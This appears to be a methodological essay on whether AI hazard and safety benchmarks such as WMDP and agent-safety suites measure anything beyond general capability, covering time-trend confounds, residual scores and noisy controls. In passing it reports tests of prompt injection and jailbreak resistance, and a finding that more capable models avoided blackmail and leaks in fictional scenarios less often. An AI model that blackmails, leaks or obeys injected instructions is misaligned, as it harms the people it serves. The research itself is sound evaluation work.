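The sign of the correlation doesn't matter for the discriminant check, because inverting a score reverses the order of the models without adding any information about them. Ren and colleagues describe GPQA as a "construct redundancy" that offers little beyond general capability, based on a correlation of 77.7%. The correlations for the WMDP subjects are all stronger, ranging from 81.1% to 87.5%. If 77.7% makes GPQA redundant, then these correlations give no reason to treat WMDP scores as a separate measurement, at least for ranking these models.

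A hazard may be real even if its benchmark scores follow general capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that the potential for weaponisation rises significantly as models become more capable, but the correlation supports only the narrower claim that more capable models have more of the knowledge that WMDP tests.

Ren and colleagues found less uniform results on a second hazard suite, CyberSecEval 2, a collection of cybersecurity tests from Meta. The rate at which models suggested safe code correlated with capability at −85.8%, so more capable models tended to suggest insecure code more often. The rate of safe responses on the tests based on MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques correlated at +40.4%. Resistance to prompt injection, an attack that uses hostile text to override a model's instructions, correlated at −18.6%. These tests share a suite and a subject but clearly don't measure the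 same thing, which is another example of the jingle problem.

### One ability or two

Two years later, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's approach on a larger scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They collected scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or refusal. They kept 48 benchmarks after dropping four on which the leading models were barely ahead of the middle ones and four on which scores depended too much on whether a model followed the required answer format.

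Excluding summarisation, which was distinct from the other categories, the average rank correlation between capability benchmarks with the same label was almost exactly equal to the average between those with different labels. If reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities, reasoning benchmarks should correlate more strongly with one another than with knowledge benchmarks. It is harder to argue that benchmarks can isolate a narrow concept such as biosecurity knowledge if they don't separate these broader ones.

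Desai and colleagues then analyzed answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted two versions of the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, each with the same slope for every question. The first version gives each model one ability for both benchmarks, and the second gives it a separate ability for each. They held back 20% of the answers and compared how well the two versions predicted them, using the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

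| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from two abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| All capability pairs with the same label | 0.012 |
| Unsafe behaviour and capability | 0.016 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Using two abilities instead of one helped slightly less for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test than for two reasoning tests. By contrast, one ability can't describe both refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests). Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so scores on the two kinds of test move in opposite directions.

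WMDP is the only one of the 56 benchmarks that tests hazardous knowledge. HarmBench and similar tests are also included, but they measure refusal. Desai and colleagues placed WMDP under "unsafe behaviour", together with a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a set of questions about advanced AI risks. The 0.016 in the table pools all three, with their scores reversed to run in the same direction as capability. This figure is consistent with WMDP requiring no distinct ability, but it is an average over tests that have little in common.

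That grouping includes no benchmark closely comparable to WMDP. Desai and colleagues check for mislabelled benchmarks by comparing a benchmark's average correlation with others under its current label and with those under a rival label. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15. They ignore the sign of each correlation because, by their definition, only its size bears on whether two measures differ. Applied to WMDP, the check would compare its correlation with sycophancy to its correlation with MMLU, and the result would mean little. A fair comparison needs a second benchmark of hazardous biology or cyber knowledge, preferably in another format.

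The item-level test is better than a rank correlation at showing whether hazard and general capability need separate scores. But like any correlation between benchmarks, it can't show whether the two abilities are separate inside a model, since developers may improve both at the same pace.

### The effect of a shared format

Desai and colleagues also measured how much a shared format, such as the four choices of WMDP, MMLU and GPQA, makes benchmarks agree. For every pair of benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal, they estimated together how much sharing a concept and sharing a score format affected the correlation. With three formats (multiple choice, short answers matched exactly, and long answers graded by a language model), sharing a format raised the correlation by 0.275 and sharing a concept by 0.138. When they only separated tests graded by a language model from all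 others, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

The second result is less damaging than it looks. In this subset, every test graded by a language model is a refusal test, and only one refusal test is graded in another way. A regression can therefore barely separate the effect of grading format from the difference between refusal and capability tests.

The one exception, and the most informative case, is SG-Bench's multiple-choice refusal test. Its model rankings grouped with those of other multiple-choice benchmarks, not with those of free-response refusal tests. It correlated at 0.50 with a law school admission test. Yet modeling these two tests with separate abilities improved predictions of answers to individual questions by 0.030, more than twice the usual gain for a pair of capability benchmarks. So a shared format can make two tests rank models similarly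 even when the answers to individual questions have a different structure.

Bias tests give a clearer example because they vary format and subject separately. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed much more closely than scores for gender bias from two different benchmarks, by 0.72 on average. Similarly, one team wrote WMDP's biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions in one style, and scores on the three subjects have nearly identical correlations with general capability. Knowledge of pathogens and knowledge of software flaws may rise together, but the shared design would make the correlations more alike even if they did not.

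The multiple-choice format probably adds a few points to WMDP's correlation with general capability, which isn't enough to account for it. In Ren and colleagues' data, eight of the 12 general benchmarks are multiple choice, and they correlate with the composite at 86.6% on average. The other four average 75.7%. The WMDP subjects, which are also multiple choice, average 84.9%. Much of the gap between the two groups of general benchmarks comes from MATH, a set of competition problems, at 61.5%. Without it, the second group averages 80.4%. The eight multiple-choice tests also dominate the composite, which may raise their correlation with it. Desai and colleagues found no clean separation between multiple-choice tests and tests that score short answers by exact match, which also fits a modest effect of format.

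### Newer models and refusals

No one appears to have published a repeat of the WMDP correlation on a panel of models from 2025 and 2026, partly because developers rarely publish WMDP scores. Desai and colleagues list 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Developers reported MMLU or its harder version for eight of them, and WMDP only for xAI's Grok 4.1.

Desai and colleagues come nearest, since their models include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash and their full set of correlations includes WMDP. But they didn't build a general capability score, and they leave removing the first principal component from each benchmark to future work. To check whether their findings depend on old models, they split the sample at October 2024. Capability concepts were no easier to separate among the 26 newer models than among the 27 older ones, so a knowledge test such as WMDP probably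 still follows general capability.

Safeguards have meanwhile made measurement harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues gave it. Because they scored refusals as wrong answers, its accuracy could not have exceeded 33.4%, which is not far above guessing. In March 2025, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* described refusals on the chemistry questions as "vanishingly small". The two findings concern different models and different parts of WMDP, but researchers can no longer assume that a model will answer.

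A single model's refusals can substantially lower the correlation between hazard scores and general capability. Suppose that 53 models rank identically on WMDP and on general capability, except that the most capable one refuses and comes last on WMDP. Spearman's correlation falls from 100% to 89%, or to 78% with only 26 models. If several of the strongest models refuse, WMDP will seem to measure something distinct from general capability and pass the discriminant check, even though only the models' willingness to answer has changed.

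*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) can score a model even when its most likely reply is a refusal. It compares the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the first token of its response, and takes the most probable letter as the answer. The method needs access to those probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide, and Ren and colleagues left closed models out of their main analysis partly for that reason. It also assumes that training a model to refuse doesn't change how it ranks the four letters, which researchers would have to check for each model.

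## Why mixing old and new models inflates correlations

Researchers usually estimate the correlation between hazard scores and general capability using models released over several years. If two abilities both rise with release date, they will correlate across these models even if neither influences the other. A typical model from 2026 is much better at both virology and algebra than a typical model from 2023, even if developers had to work on the two subjects separately.

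Statisticians have long known about this problem. Yule (1926), in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations Between Time-Series*, found a correlation above 0.95 between England's mortality rate and the share of marriages held in the Church of England from 1866 to 1911. Both were falling, but the decline in Church of England marriages did not cause the decline in mortality.

Series with no steady trend can mislead in the same way. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each a series of 50 values in which every value is the previous one plus a random step. A standard test at the 5% level should have found a relationship in about five pairs, but it found relationships in 76. The test treats the 50 values as independent pieces of evidence, although each value is mostly a repeat of the one before.

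### A worked example

Suppose a model's biology score and mathematics score each equal its release time plus a random amount with variance 1. The two random amounts are independent, so only the date connects the scores. Release time, with variance V, adds V to the variance of each score and V to their covariance, which measures how much they vary together. The random amounts add 1 to each variance and nothing to the covariance. The correlation is therefore:

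V / (V + 1)

If the unit of time is a quarter of a year, each score rises by one point per quarter. The correlation then depends on how long a period the models cover:

| Release dates spread evenly over | Variance of release time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years and 7 months | 9 | 0.90 |
| 1 year | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| 5 months | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The abilities are equally unrelated in all three rows. The only difference is which models the researcher included.

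Any factor that varies widely across models and raises both scores can inflate their correlation, as release time does. Differences in model size may have inflated the WMDP correlations this way.

### How closely real scores follow the calendar

Real scores rise with release date. Across 757 models in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of quality-adjusted AI prices, general capability had a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date.

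Hazard scores can follow release date even more closely. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives Kendall correlations between release date and success at the largest computing budget tested. The correlation was 0.944 for cyber capture-the-flag tasks, which means that the later model did better in about 97% of pairs of models. It was 0.867 for FrontierMath. Cyber and FrontierMath scores would therefore rank those models much alike, even if the two skills had nothing in common. The correlation was 0.414 for SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, and only 0.067 for HealthBench, a test of health advice, so newer models don't automatically do better on every test.

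Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time. Release date alone accounted for between 47% of the variation (on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems) and 72% (on GPQA). After he subtracted these trends, the first principal component's share of the variation in his five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between them fell to 0.71. He gives the original average as 0.82, but he also reports that figure for a different set of eight benchmarks, and the size of the first component implies about 0.87 for these five. On either figure, most of the correlation remained, so a shared straight-line trend doesn't fully explain why the scores are correlated.

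### Epoch AI's benchmark correlations

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between every pair of benchmarks in a set from its database. Each benchmark in the set shared at least five models with each of the others. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

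The published analysis gives 17 benchmarks in its summary but 15 in its methods section, which also swaps the two category figures. The Epoch AI newsletter version gives 15 benchmarks and 0.79 for pairs within a category, so 15 is probably the right count and the swap is almost certainly a mistake.

Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these correlations. One benchmark it compares, METR's time horizons, measures how long a task models can complete and includes models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. Epoch AI also notes that some of the correlations use few models. A correlation of 0.73 from five models is compatible with a true value from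 about −0.4 to 0.98.

The small gap between 0.79 and 0.68 might suggest that the categories hardly matter, but a time trend can hide a large difference. To see this, extend the worked example so that each subject also has its own ability with variance 1, which every test of that subject shares:

| | Two biology tests | A biology test and a mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2 years and 7 months | 0.91 | 0.82 |
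| Models from 5 months | 0.56 | 0.11 |

The gap is 0.09 across all the models and 0.45 among models of similar age. So even with Epoch AI's gap of 0.11, subject-specific abilities could still matter a good deal among models released at the same time. For the same reason, a high correlation between a hazard benchmark and general capability across several years of models is weak evidence that the benchmark lacks hazard-specific signal.

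### Comparing models of one generation

The most direct remedy is to compare only models of one generation. Krakauer divided his models into eras by training method and calculated the average correlation among four benchmarks in each:

| Era | Models | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 |

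Krakauer takes the decline as a sign that models are specialising, especially since reasoning models arrived. Four models are too few to establish this. A correlation of 0.43 from four models is compatible with almost any true value, and averaging six such correlations from the same four models helps only a little. The seven-model sample in *Safety, or Just Capability?* was misleading because it was also too small.

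The second cost of this approach is that a narrow range of ability also lowers correlations. Recent models score close to 100% on older tests such as MMLU, so the differences between their scores are small and measurement error accounts for more of them. The worked example gives the same correlations, 0.90 across all the models and 0.20 within a generation, if both scores depend on a single real ability instead of release time and the random amounts are measurement error. In that case, the two tests measure exactly the same thing despite the low correlation within a generation. A low correlation within a generation is therefore not enough to show hazard-specific signal, and researchers also need to know how reliable both tests are.

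They must also decide where a generation begins and ends. In the sample that Desai and colleagues split at October 2024, the newer group spans at least the period from Claude 3.5 Haiku, released that month, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In the worked example, a year of progress can produce a correlation of 0.57. Capability also varies with model size. The same sample includes Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones will usually be better at most things.

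### Correlating changes between successive models

Researchers can also correlate the gains in scores from one model to the next. A steady trend adds the same amount to every gain, so it doesn't affect the correlation. In Granger and Newbold's simulations, using changes instead of levels cut false findings from 76 in 100 to 8 in 100.

They also cite a real example, a 1971 analysis of British consumption from 1947 to 1962. Two economic variables, one of them the money stock, appeared to explain 99% of the variation in consumption. When the analyst used yearly changes instead, the same variables explained none of the variation.

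For hazard benchmarks, this method would show whether a model that improves unusually fast in general also improves unusually fast at, say, chemistry. Its main drawback is noise, because each gain contains the measurement error of both the old score and the new one. If the error in each score has variance 1, the error in each gain has variance 2. Even if the true gains on two tests were identical and had variance 1, the measured gains would correlate at only 1/3.

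Models are also released at irregular intervals. Scores on both tests rise more over a longer gap, so part of the trend remains unless the researcher adjusts for the time between models.

It can be hard to decide which model succeeds which, and the choice can change a measured trend. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which is not about hazards, measured how far models' one-word answers depart from those of other models. Newer releases might include more developers whose models give conventional answers, which would look like a trend over time, so the study looked for the trend within each developer's own line of models. Across 58 models from six developers, unconventional answers became slightly rarer with each release, with a correlation of −0.27. When the study separated small models from flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance.

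The same mistake would cause a larger error with capability scores. If a researcher treats a small model as the successor to a flagship, scores will fall on every test. These changes will correlate strongly, but only because the new model is smaller.

Granger and Newbold recommend analysing the changes between successive values when each value is close to the last, though not as a universal solution. They suggest analysing both the levels and the changes and interpreting the results together.

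### Controlling for release date or compute

Another option is to keep every model, predict each score from release date, subtract the prediction, and correlate what remains. In the worked example, only the independent random amounts would remain, so the correlation would be zero.

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted for date using 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so the same model can appear several times. Zhu extracted three factors, and the adjustment lowered the largest factor's share of the variation they captured from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. The 95% interval for this change is very wide, from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7.

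The result also depended on what counted as one model. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. This reversed the verdict, because Zhu had decided in advance to require a drop of at least 15 points.

Training compute is another possible control. It measures scale more directly than a date does, but developers of the most capable models rarely publish it. Zhu had figures for 58 configurations. In that group, adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3 points. Zhu attributes this to overlap between the two controls, since later models are also larger. Adding a control can also raise or lower a share because it removes variation from the smaller factors too.

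Size had a clearer effect among the openly available models that Kearns studied. Zhu reports that removing this effect lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

The accuracy of these adjustments depends on the assumed relationship between the control and the score. Zhu removed a straight-line trend, although an S-shaped curve fit the relationship between date and general capability slightly better. Any curvature the line missed would remain in every benchmark's scores and make them correlate. Adjusting for date also can't account for differences in size between models released together. A one-billion-parameter model from 2025 would fall far below the trend on almost every test, and a few such models could create a strong correlation even after the adjustment.

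### Resampling whole families

Models from the same developer often share training data, design and sometimes an entire base model, so three related models provide less evidence than three unrelated ones. Counting them as independent makes a correlation look more precise than it is.

Desai and colleagues allowed for this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. They drew whole model families, such as all the Llama 3 models together, instead of one model at a time as in an ordinary bootstrap, and recalculated the correlations for each sample. The spread of the results gives the margin of error.

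The 53 models belong to 31 families. If models in the same family were identical, the sample would effectively contain only 31 models, and the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 would widen from about 0.68–0.88 to about 0.62–0.90. Models in the same family do differ, so the right interval usually lies between these two. *The One-Word Census* found that DeepSeek models built on the same base could give very different answers, and attributed the differences to later training.

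The definition of a family also matters. Desai and colleagues treat Qwen 2, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 as three families, although Alibaba made them all and may have reused much of the data. Grouping by developer instead would leave 15 groups, which is few for a reliable bootstrap.

Resampling by family doesn't remove the time trend. If every family improved over the same years, a correlation of 0.90 due entirely to that trend would stay near 0.90, though its margin of error would be more accurate.

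### What the trend contains

The other three remedies all reduce or remove the trend, which may be what a safety evaluator cares about. As Zhu points out, newer models have better data, algorithms and training, so adjusting for date removes real progress along with any coincidence of timing. If rising general capability makes models better at breaking into servers, controlling for date removes much of the variation in that cause, so a weak correlation afterwards would not mean that general capability is harmless. Scores and dates alone can't show whether it is the cause, or whether the deep or the contingent reading of general capability is correct.

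The right method therefore depends on the question:

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Correlation across all models | Do generally stronger models, of any age, have higher hazard scores? |
| Correlation within a generation | Among models released at about the same time, do the stronger ones have higher hazard scores? |
| Correlation between changes | When a new model gains more than usual in general capability, does it also gain more than usual on the hazard test? |
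| Control for release date | Are models that are ahead of their time in general also ahead on the hazard test? |
| Control for compute | Do models that do unusually well for their training compute also do unusually well on the hazard test? |
| Resampling families | How much might the answer change with a different set of model families? |

A government tracking whether hazards are growing needs the raw trend in hazard scores, and the correlation across all models can show whether a general index has kept pace with that trend. An evaluator deciding whether to skip a biology test on a new model needs to compare models within a generation. Across all the models in the worked example, which span 2 years and 7 months, knowing a model's mathematics score cuts the typical error in guessing its biology score from 3.2 points to 1.4. Among models released within five months of each other, it cuts the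 error only from 1.12 points to 1.10, so skipping the biology test would lose nearly all the information about how those models differ in biology.

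## Hazard scores with general capability removed

Adjusting for release date removes whatever changes with time, not only general capability. Researchers who want the hazard-specific signal can instead remove general capability directly, by predicting each model's hazard score from its general capability and subtracting the prediction from the actual score. The difference is the residual score.

### Computing a residual

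The prediction comes from a straight line through the scores of a panel of models:

predicted hazard score = average hazard score + b × (general score − average general score)

residual score = actual hazard score − predicted hazard score

The slope b is the correlation r between the two scores, multiplied by the standard deviation of the hazard scores and divided by the standard deviation of the general scores.

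In a hypothetical panel of models, hazard scores average 60% with a standard deviation of 12 points, and a general capability index averages 140 with a standard deviation of 6. The scores and the index correlate at 0.86, about as strongly as WMDP biology and general capability did in 2024. The regression line therefore has a slope of 0.86 × 12 / 6, or 1.72 points of hazard score per index point. For a new model with an index of 146, the line predicts a hazard score of 60 + 1.72 × 6 = 70.3%. The model scores 75%, so its residual is +4.7 points.

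Educational researchers have long used the same calculation to measure pupils' progress. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, describe the "residual gain" as the distance between a pupil's later test score and the line that predicts it from an earlier score.

A partial correlation does the same for a pair of tests. It is the correlation between their residuals once the same general index has been subtracted from both. For hazard tests H and K and general index G, it is:

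(r_HK − r_HG × r_KG) / √((1 − r_HG²) × (1 − r_KG²))

Suppose a biology test and a chemistry test correlate at 0.80 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.81 respectively with the general capability index. Controlling for the index reduces the correlation between the two tests to 0.35, less than half its original value.

Across the panel, residuals have no correlation with the index, but they still correlate with the original hazard scores at √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the hazard scores and the index. With r = 0.86, that is 0.51. The weaker r is, the less the subtraction changes the scores. *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience* (Elman, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) examines a similar method in dementia research, which counts people as resilient if their memory is better than their brain scan predicts. In 839 people, memory correlated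 at 0.56 with the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The "resilience" residual then correlated at 0.83 with memory itself, so it mostly reproduced the memory score.

Elman and colleagues add that a single brain measure rarely captures all of the damage, so the residual also includes the effects of the damage it misses. A general capability index has the same weakness. If the index consists only of question-answering tests, the residual of a cyber agent test still includes general skills such as operating software, which look like hazard-specific signal.

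### Why residuals are noisy

The residual keeps all the measurement error in the hazard score and adds some of the error in the index. It also varies much less than the hazard score, because the subtraction removes most of what the two tests share. Error therefore makes up a larger part of what remains. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, and both scores are standardised, the reliability of the residual is:

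1 − [(1 − rel_H) + r² × (1 − rel_G)] / (1 − r²)

rel_H and rel_G are the reliabilities of the hazard score and the index. The term in square brackets is the error variance, and 1 − r² is the total variance of the residual. With r = 0.86 and a hazard reliability of 0.90, the total variance is 0.26 and the hazard test alone contributes 0.10 of error variance, so the residual's reliability is 0.62 even with a perfectly reliable index. An index with a reliability of 0.95 adds another 0.037 of error variance and lowers the residual's reliability to 0.47.

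| Correlation between hazard score and index | Residual reliability, perfect index | Residual reliability, index reliability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

Residuals are therefore least reliable for the tests that track general capability most closely, which is where a separate hazard signal would be most interesting. For the new model above, the error in the residual has a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so its residual of +4.7 is compatible with true values from about −4 to +13.

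Psychologists have found that residual scores can be unreliable even when the original tests are reliable. Khng and Lee (2014), in *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, asked 178 teenagers to count characters. The hard condition used misleading numerals, such as three 2s. An easier condition used asterisks, and another used numerals that matched the count. Reaction times in each condition had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93. Hard-condition times correlated at 0.92 with the asterisk times and 0.89 with the matching-numeral times. Removing each of these separately left residuals with reliabilities of 0.05 and 0.25, respectively. The formula for residual reliability gives 0.03 and 0.22, and the differences come from rounding in the published figures.

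Dividing each reaction time by the person's accuracy left the component reliabilities unchanged but lowered the correlations to 0.71 and 0.66, and the residuals had reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.77. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change*, a study of mental-health trials, two measurements with reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.95 correlated at only 0.55, and the residual's reliability was 0.90. Residuals are therefore not always noisy, and anyone who reports one can calculate its reliability.

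Subtracting the general index from a domain index on the same scale, such as Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, also produces a score with low reliability. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the reliability of a difference between two equally variable scores as (sum of their reliabilities − 2r) / (2 − 2r), where r is their correlation. With the same three figures as before (0.90, 0.95 and 0.86), the result is 0.46.

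The reliability of the ECI also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI's margins of error for o1 and o3 imply a standard error of about 0.9 points. With that error, reliability is about 0.98 among models whose index values have a standard deviation of 7 points, but about 0.80 among models of one generation with a standard deviation of 2 points. Comparing models of similar age removes the time trend, but it also narrows the spread of index values and so makes the index a less reliable control for general capability.

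Errors in the two scores may also be correlated. Cronbach and Furby call two measurements "linked" when they are made under the same conditions, such as in a single sitting. Two benchmarks that run through the same software are linked. If the software cuts off long answers, models that write long answers score lower on both tests, which raises the correlation between the scores for a reason unrelated to the abilities being tested.

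Cronbach and Furby concluded that such scores are "rarely useful" and worked well for only one of the four purposes researchers had used them for. To find how a true difference relates to a third measure, they recommend calculating the relationship directly from the tests' variances and covariances, adjusting for reliability, instead of first computing a score for each person. By that standard, a residual is a poor way to label one model as unusually dangerous, but data from a panel of models can still show whether two hazard tests share anything beyond general capability.

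### How a noisy control creates false signal

Noise in the hazard test hides signal, but noise in the index can create it. Suppose a biology and a chemistry test measure nothing except general capability. Each correlates at 0.9 with true general capability, so they correlate at 0.81 with each other. If the index were perfect, their partial correlation would be exactly zero. With an index reliability of 0.90, each test correlates with the index at 0.9 × √0.90 = 0.854, and the partial correlation is:

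(0.81 − 0.729) / (1 − 0.729) = 0.30

An analyst could easily mistake general capability that the index missed for knowledge of dangerous science that both tests measure.

| Reliability of the index | Partial correlation between the two tests |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.46 |

Random error in the general capability index spreads the models out along it, which flattens the fitted line. Models with truly high general capability then tend to score above the line on both tests, and those with truly low capability below it, so the two sets of residuals correlate.

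Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In their simulation of 120 summer days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left it at 0.33 and statistically significant. Over 10,000 repetitions, controlling for the ratings left a significant false relationship 92% of the time.

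Larger samples make the mistake more likely, because the false correlation does not shrink as data are added and becomes easier to detect. A false partial correlation of 0.30 would reach significance at the 5% level about a quarter of the time with 20 models, more than half the time with 50 and about 86% of the time with 100. Extremely unreliable measures cause fewer false findings, because they make every correlation too small to detect. In Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, the error rate typically peaks at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, but it can still be very high at 0.8.

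They also examined the related argument that two measures must be distinct if each predicts an outcome while the other is held constant. Two noisy measures of one trait will often meet this condition. With reliabilities of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and 300 participants, people using this argument would wrongly conclude that there are two traits more than 65% of the time. A hazard benchmark and a general index could therefore both help to predict some harmful task even if they measure the same trait.

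Westfall and Yarkoni's remedy is structural equation modelling, which treats each observed score as a true score plus error and estimates the relationships between the true scores. If each trait has only one measure, the analyst has to assume its reliability, and they recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumptions. In one of their examples, two similar personality traits both predicted drug use as long as their measures had a reliability of at least 0.5, a reasonable assumption given the earlier literature.

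The result can be sensitive to the assumed reliability of the index. In the biology and chemistry example, the index's real reliability is 0.90. Assuming 0.95 leaves a false partial correlation of 0.18, while assuming 0.85 overcorrects and gives −0.33. When tests correlate this strongly with general capability, an analyst who is unsure of the index's reliability by a few hundredths can't tell whether any shared signal remains.

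### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?*, the July 2026 audit whose seven-model sample proved misleading, applies this method to real scores. It ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if recorded agent sessions are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful multi-step tasks. Only five models completed the fourth, AgentDojo. All four measure behaviour or judgement, so their results are evidence about the method but only weak evidence about models' hazardous knowledge.

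The researchers represented general capability as the average of each model's standardised scores on 500 MMLU and 198 GPQA questions, which they ran themselves under one procedure. They then replaced all scores with ranks, predicted the ranks on each safety test and each outcome from the capability ranks, and correlated the residuals.

Correlations from small panels of models were unstable even before any adjustment. The correlation between R-Judge specificity (the share of harmless sessions that a model recognises as harmless) and safety on AgentHarm was −0.64 among seven models but +0.02 among 18. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave correlations ranging from −0.22 to +0.39.

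They then compared the safety tests with three outside measures: success in 40 simulated customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios, and resistance to 50 harmful requests under three jailbreak templates. A higher score is always better or safer.

| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, no adjustment | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
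| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

More capable models tended to succeed at more tasks but avoid misaligned acts less. Removing general capability therefore lowers a strong model's task success relative to other models and raises its score for avoiding blackmail. The relationship between capability and avoiding misaligned acts is much less certain. It weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when the researchers added newer models to make a panel of 40, and the 95% intervals for both figures include zero.

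After adjustment for general capability, none of the safety tests had a detectable correlation with task success. This is weak evidence that no correlation exists, because the study had only 18 models. With that sample, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability would take about 85 models, and a panel of that size would be just as likely to detect a spurious correlation of 0.3 caused by a noisy capability index.

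After adjusting for general capability, AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance correlate at +0.72. A noisy measure of capability probably didn't create this correlation, since that would require both tests to depend on capability, and jailbreak resistance barely did (+0.08). The agreement is expected, though, because both tests score whether a model complies with harmful requests, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* therefore treats it as convergent evidence.

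The size of the correlation is uncertain. When the researchers resampled whole developers to account for related models, as Desai and colleagues did with model families, the interval ran from +0.17 to +0.97. Two models also had no valid AgentHarm result. The correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78 whatever scores the researchers gave them, but the interval included zero when both were given high safety scores.

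Its tests were more reliable than those in the earlier examples. Most had a reliability of 0.96 or higher when the researchers compared random halves of the questions, although the blackmail and leak scenarios reached only 0.70. With a reliability of 0.96 for a hazard test and 0.97 for the index, and a correlation of 0.86 between them, a residual would have a reliability of 0.76. But comparing halves of one run measures only the variation due to the choice of questions. The researchers ran each model once, so variation between runs would lower these figures by an unknown amount.

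### Percentages or log-odds

A residual also depends on the scale of the scores. Log-odds, or logits, are the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% is as large as one from 50% to 67%. The choice can decide whether a model is above or below expectation, as in this invented panel:

| Model | General capability | Hazard score | Hazard score in log-odds |
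|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| B | 2 | 88% | 2.0 |
| C | 4 | 98% | 3.9 |

A fourth model has a general capability of 2 and a hazard score of 84%. A straight line fitted to the first three models' percentages predicts 79%, so the residual is +5 points. A straight line fitted to their log-odds predicts 1.96 (88%), but the model's score is 1.66, so the residual is −0.3. The model is therefore better at the hazardous subject than its general capability predicts when scores are measured in percentages, and worse when they are measured in log-odds.

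Percentages cause the most trouble for the newest models, which tend to fall beyond the panel's range. The first line predicts a hazard score of 127% for a model with a general capability of 6.

Log-odds suit an index such as the ECI, which already assumes an S-shaped curve between capability and scores. Using them is still an assumption, and they magnify small differences near 0% and 100%, where a few wrongly marked questions can change a model's log-odds a lot. Like the ECI's curve, they do not account for guessing on four-choice tests.

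The audit used ranks, which don't change when percentages are converted to log-odds. But ranks leave out the size of the gap between models, so they can obscure a sudden jump in a hazardous skill, which an evaluator would want to see. It is safer to compute residuals on both the percentage and log-odds scales and distrust any whose sign changes between them.

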